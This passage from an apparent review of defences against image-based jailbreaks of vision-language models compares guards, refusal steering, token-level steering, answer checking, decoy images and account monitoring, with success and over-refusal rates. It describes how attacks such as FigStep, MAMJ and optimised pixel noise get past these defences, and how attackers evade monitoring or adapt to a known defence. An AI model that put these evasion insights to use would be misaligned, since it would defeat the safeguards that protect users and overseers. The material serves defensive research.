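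A useless guard can still look effective if the model behind it refuses the requests. With a text-only guard on InternVL3-8B, 91 of the 100 picture requests ended in refusal, but the guard had blocked none of those 91. With GuardReasoner-VL, all 100 ended in refusal, and the guard had blocked 99 of them. Evaluators can tell a guard's blocks from the model's refusals without extra work, because they know the fixed message their own guard returns.

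Guards also block harmless requests. The published differences between block rates imply that WildGuard blocked 13% of ordinary harmless text requests and 78% of harmless ones chosen to look dangerous. Llama Guard 3 blocked about 1% and 10%, but it caught fewer harmful requests.

Developers can move this balance by adjusting the guard's threshold. Suppose the risk scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them catches 84% of harmful requests and blocks 16% of harmless ones. Lowering it by half a standard deviation catches 93% of harmful requests but blocks 31% of harmless ones. Anthropic describes the same trade-off for its classifiers. It gave Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, accepting that this would block more harmless requests.

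### Training

Safety training can in principle cover any kind of image change if the training examples include it, but D'Incà and colleagues point out that unsafe examples with images are much harder to collect than unsafe text. Yang, Stice and colleagues found that retraining a model to narrow the gap between its image and text vectors can also make it safer.

Training may stop the attacks in its examples but few others. In the *PHANTOM* tests, disguised writing almost stopped working between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but crowded composites were hardly affected. Anthropic's change could have been in training or in a filter.

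OpenAI now uses automated attackers to generate training examples. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set isn't specific to image attacks, so the improvement may not carry over to altered images. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra refuses harmless requests less often, which suggests better robustness doesn't always require a stricter model.

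### Steering the internal state

A provider with access to the model's internal state can strengthen the signal that leads to refusal. D'Incà and colleagues call their version Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). It takes the refusal direction d from text examples and subtracts the average effect of plain coloured images, μ, from the internal state h. If the result points towards refusal, MARS pushes the state further that way:

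$$h' = \begin{cases} h + r\,d & \text{if } (h-\mu)\cdot d > 0\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The length of the push, r, is the distance from the adjusted state to the average for text requests the model accepts or the average for those it refuses, whichever is nearer. MARS applies the push in one chosen layer, as the model produces the first token of its answer. An input that points only slightly towards refusal still gets a full push, which may explain some of the needless refusals.

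The researchers asked five open models to describe safe and unsafe pictures. They also tested the models on HADES, which pairs harmful pictures with unsafe instructions, and on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. Each cell shows the result without and with MARS.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused (%) | Safe pictures refused (%) | Safe answers on HADES (%) | MMMU accuracy (%) |
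|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 43.3 | 0.1 / 1.3 | 37.4 / 82.1 | 39.8 / 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 / 68.1 | 0.1 / 7.3 | 41.0 / 97.6 | 50.1 / 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 / 70.4 | 0.5 / 10.3 | 62.6 / 79.8 | 51.3 / 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 / 78.5 | 0.1 / 2.2 | 92.0 / 99.6 | 50.8 / 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 / 51.1 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 91.2 / 99.8 | 50.8 / 38.2 |

MARS made every model safer on both tests, and four of the five kept their accuracy. The exception, Qwen3.5, lost 12.6 points on MMMU, a large loss for a model that already gave safe answers to 91.2% of HADES. SASA, which trains a classifier on unsafe examples with images, often refused more of the unsafe pictures, but it also made Gemma 3 refuse 71.1% of safe ones and cut Qwen3.5's MMMU accuracy to 30.8%.

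Neither test used pixel noise optimised against the model. MARS can help only if some of the refusal signal remains, and an attacker could try to remove that signal.

Li and colleagues tested a defence against optimised noise. Their attack works partly by drawing attention away from the tokens at the start of the input, so the defence adds a constant b to the attention scores of the system tokens. This multiplies their weight by e^b before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. In LLaVA, the attack had cut the share of attention on these tokens from 34.2% to 6.1%. With b = 2, a share of 6.1% would rise to about 32%.

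On Qwen-VL, b = 2 cut the ASR from 88% to 26%. Smaller values had little effect, with an ASR of 76% at b = 0.5 and 84% at b = 1. The test had only 50 requests, so the gap between those two results is four answers and could easily be chance. At b = 2 the model also wrote shorter answers, and the researchers mention side effects but did not measure accuracy on harmless questions. Some of the drop in ASR may therefore have occurred because the model no longer worked properly.

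They also tried to detect the attack by checking for unusually low attention to the system tokens. Many attack inputs looked normal by this measure, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that successful attacks cut this attention by about 80%.

### Steering the choice of words

Other defences act on each token as the model writes. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier to score how harmful the answer would become with each of the most likely next tokens. The model then picks its next token by these scores instead of its usual probabilities. Because every candidate was already likely, the text should stay fluent. When an input looks harmful, SafeSteer also shifts the model's internal state to make a harmful picture resemble harmful text, which the model recognises more easily. The published formula appears to shift it the opposite way, probably because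 of a misprint.

The next table compares SafeSteer with two defences that check finished answers. Each cell gives FigStep's success rate, the refusal rate on harmless requests, and accuracy on MM-Vet, a general benchmark of questions about images.

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | Qwen3-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 / 15.8 / 31.0 | 35.2 / 21.3 / 57.5 | 12.6 / 22.2 / 46.6 |
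| SafeSteer | 23.4 / 14.0 / 27.6 | 1.8 / 15.4 / 52.2 | 0.6 / 11.3 / 56.0 |
| ECSO | 25.4 / 16.7 / 27.9 | 25.4 / 21.3 / 16.1 | 13.2 / 21.2 / 47.5 |
| MLLM-Protector | 34.4 / 22.2 / 22.4 | 14.6 / 24.2 / 39.0 | 11.2 / 25.6 / 41.9 |

SafeSteer nearly eliminated FigStep's success on the two Qwen models and slowed Qwen2.5-VL by only 5%. It also reduced needless refusals, though the researchers detected refusals by stock phrases such as an apology and could have missed any that SafeSteer caused a model to word differently. SafeSteer relies on the model's own ability to recognise harm, and FigStep still succeeded 23.4% of the time on LLaVA, which has the weakest safety training of the three.

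The accuracy scores may also be inflated, because the researchers took 200 harmless examples from MM-Vet when they first studied how to separate harmful from harmless inputs. If the final classifier was trained on the same examples, it would do unusually well on MM-Vet. Their breakdown for Qwen2.5-VL also contains an error, because three versions of the defence have the same ASR for typographic images and two of the averages don't match the figures they average.

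### Checking the answer

Checking the finished answer has the advantage that the method of attack doesn't matter, because harmful instructions look much the same whether pixel noise, a typographic image or a drawing produced them. MLLM-Protector uses one extra model to detect harmful answers and another to rewrite them. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, it cut FigStep's success on Qwen2.5-VL by more than half but lowered MM-Vet accuracy by 18.5 points and halved the speed.

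ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On", combines an answer check with captions. The model first answers normally, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If it flags the answer, it describes the image in words and answers again using only the description, so noise in the image should have no direct effect on the second answer. But the caption can copy a request written in the image, and the model doesn't make a second attempt if it fails to flag a harmful first answer.

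ECSO's first judgement appears to be its weak point. That check doesn't include the picture, so the model can miss harm that is clear only from the image. On HADES, ECSO raised the share of safe answers from 41.0% to 91.3% on Molmo2 but only from 62.6% to 65.7% on InternVL3.5, and it slightly lowered the share on Gemma 3.

Zeng and colleagues found that ECSO cut Qwen2.5-VL's speed by 70% and its MM-Vet accuracy from 57.5% to 16.1%. D'Incà and colleagues found no loss on MMMU with any of their five models, so the drop in accuracy may be specific to Qwen2.5-VL or to how Zeng and colleagues set up ECSO.

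### Can an extra picture strengthen the defence?

In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues reported in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* that attaching an unrelated decoy picture made ECSO far more effective against text requests disguised as computer code or formal logic. ECSO normally does nothing without an image, so the decoy switches it on. With ECSO running, adding a decoy cut the code attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 83% to 10%. A blank canvas worked about as well.

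The decoy also raised that model's refusals of harmless requests from 11% to 78%. Attaching it only when a second model classified the text as disguised brought that rate back to 11%. This worked against the code attack, which the second model almost always detected, but the second model detected only 12% to 16% of the logic attacks.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues then found that most of the main reported effect came from the test software. At each internal step, the software had given ECSO the original plain request instead of the disguised text. A real defender would never have the plain request. After they corrected this, the fall that had been largest in their new measurements shrank from 63 points to 3. Of seven combinations of model and attack, three still showed falls of 15 to 27 points and four showed no clear effect.

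Further tests on two open models traced the error to ECSO's last step, where the model was answering the plain request, which it could easily refuse, instead of the disguised attack. With the correct text, ECSO made no significant difference to the ASR on either model. Since all the attacks were disguised text, these results provide little evidence about how well captions protect against altered images.

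### How MAMJ fared

Cui and colleagues tested MAMJ, the trained attacking model, against four defences on GPT-4o. AdaShield adds protective instructions to the prompt, and VLMGuard-R1 rewrites the prompt. Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard are separate filters, and an attack counted as a success only if the answer also got past the filter. The table gives the ASR on MM-SafetyBench.

| Defence | VisCo (%) | IDEATOR (%) | MAMJ (%) |
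|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 61.9 | 82.0 |
| AdaShield | 39.4 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 34.7 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 39.6 | 41.1 | 54.2 |
| LlavaGuard | 44.2 | 49.6 | 64.2 |

Every defence tested lowered MAMJ's success rate, by 18 to 33 percentage points, but MAMJ still succeeded about half the time against the best one. AdaShield's effect varied widely by subject. It cut MAMJ's success rate from 93.9% to 42.9% on hate speech, but only from 67.1% to 65.3% on financial advice. Protective instructions like AdaShield's may help most when a request is obviously harmful.

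Some of the smaller differences are noise. With Llama Guard 4, IDEATOR's success on malware requests rose from 29 to 34 out of 44. A filter can only remove successes from a given set of answers, so the two runs must have produced different answers. Cui and colleagues tested only harmful requests here, so we don't know how often these defences refuse harmless ones. They also reused the attacker they had trained against undefended GPT-4o, and an attacker trained against one of these defences might do better.

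### Watching the account

Monitoring works best against attacks that need many queries. If each random picture has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker allowed 7,200 attempts has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after 50 attempts lowers that chance to 0.5%. This limit hardly affects MAMJ, which needs only two rounds per request after training, or an attacker who prepares an image on an open model and sends it once. Attackers can also spread a search over several accounts.

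Monitoring can affect innocent users too. Imagine a service with a million users, of whom 100 are attackers. A monitor that flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 ordinary users. Suspending them all would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. As a milder option, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the system has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, according to the model's system card. The model then also refuses more requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends, so a wrongly flagged researcher would find it less useful but could keep working.

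### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and adjusts the attack to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) showed that adaptive attackers could defeat 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Those defences were not built for images, but the lesson applies to the results above. The attacks on compression, MARS, SafeSteer and GPT-4o's four defences were not adapted to the defence they faced. The 6% success rate after JPEG compression therefore shows how often existing attack images still work, not how often a determined attacker would succeed. It helps estimate the risk from people who copy published attack images. Estimating the risk from determined attackers requires a test in which they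 know the defence, can query the defended system and have a stated budget.

The decoy study ran a test of this kind on GPT-4o mini with 50 requests. An image designed to mislead the captioning step raised the code attack's ASR from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% for the undefended model. The defence therefore appeared to help even against this image, although the 6% is probably too low because of the same software error that affected the study's main results.

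### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI's system card of September 3, 2026 includes jailbreak tests with attackers that read GPT-6 Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt within a set budget. This standard is much harder to meet than an average over single attempts, since a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would pass only 37% of the time with a budget of 100. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had not used in the model's training. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product.

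On the card's separate safe-completion tests with text and images, GPT-6 Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a small decline on hate content was not statistically significant. The tests date back to ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, and OpenAI also used them for GPT-5.2. Nothing in their description suggests that anyone optimised the images against the model, so a good score shows that it handles openly harmful combinations of images and text, which is easier than resisting an image designed to jailbreak it.
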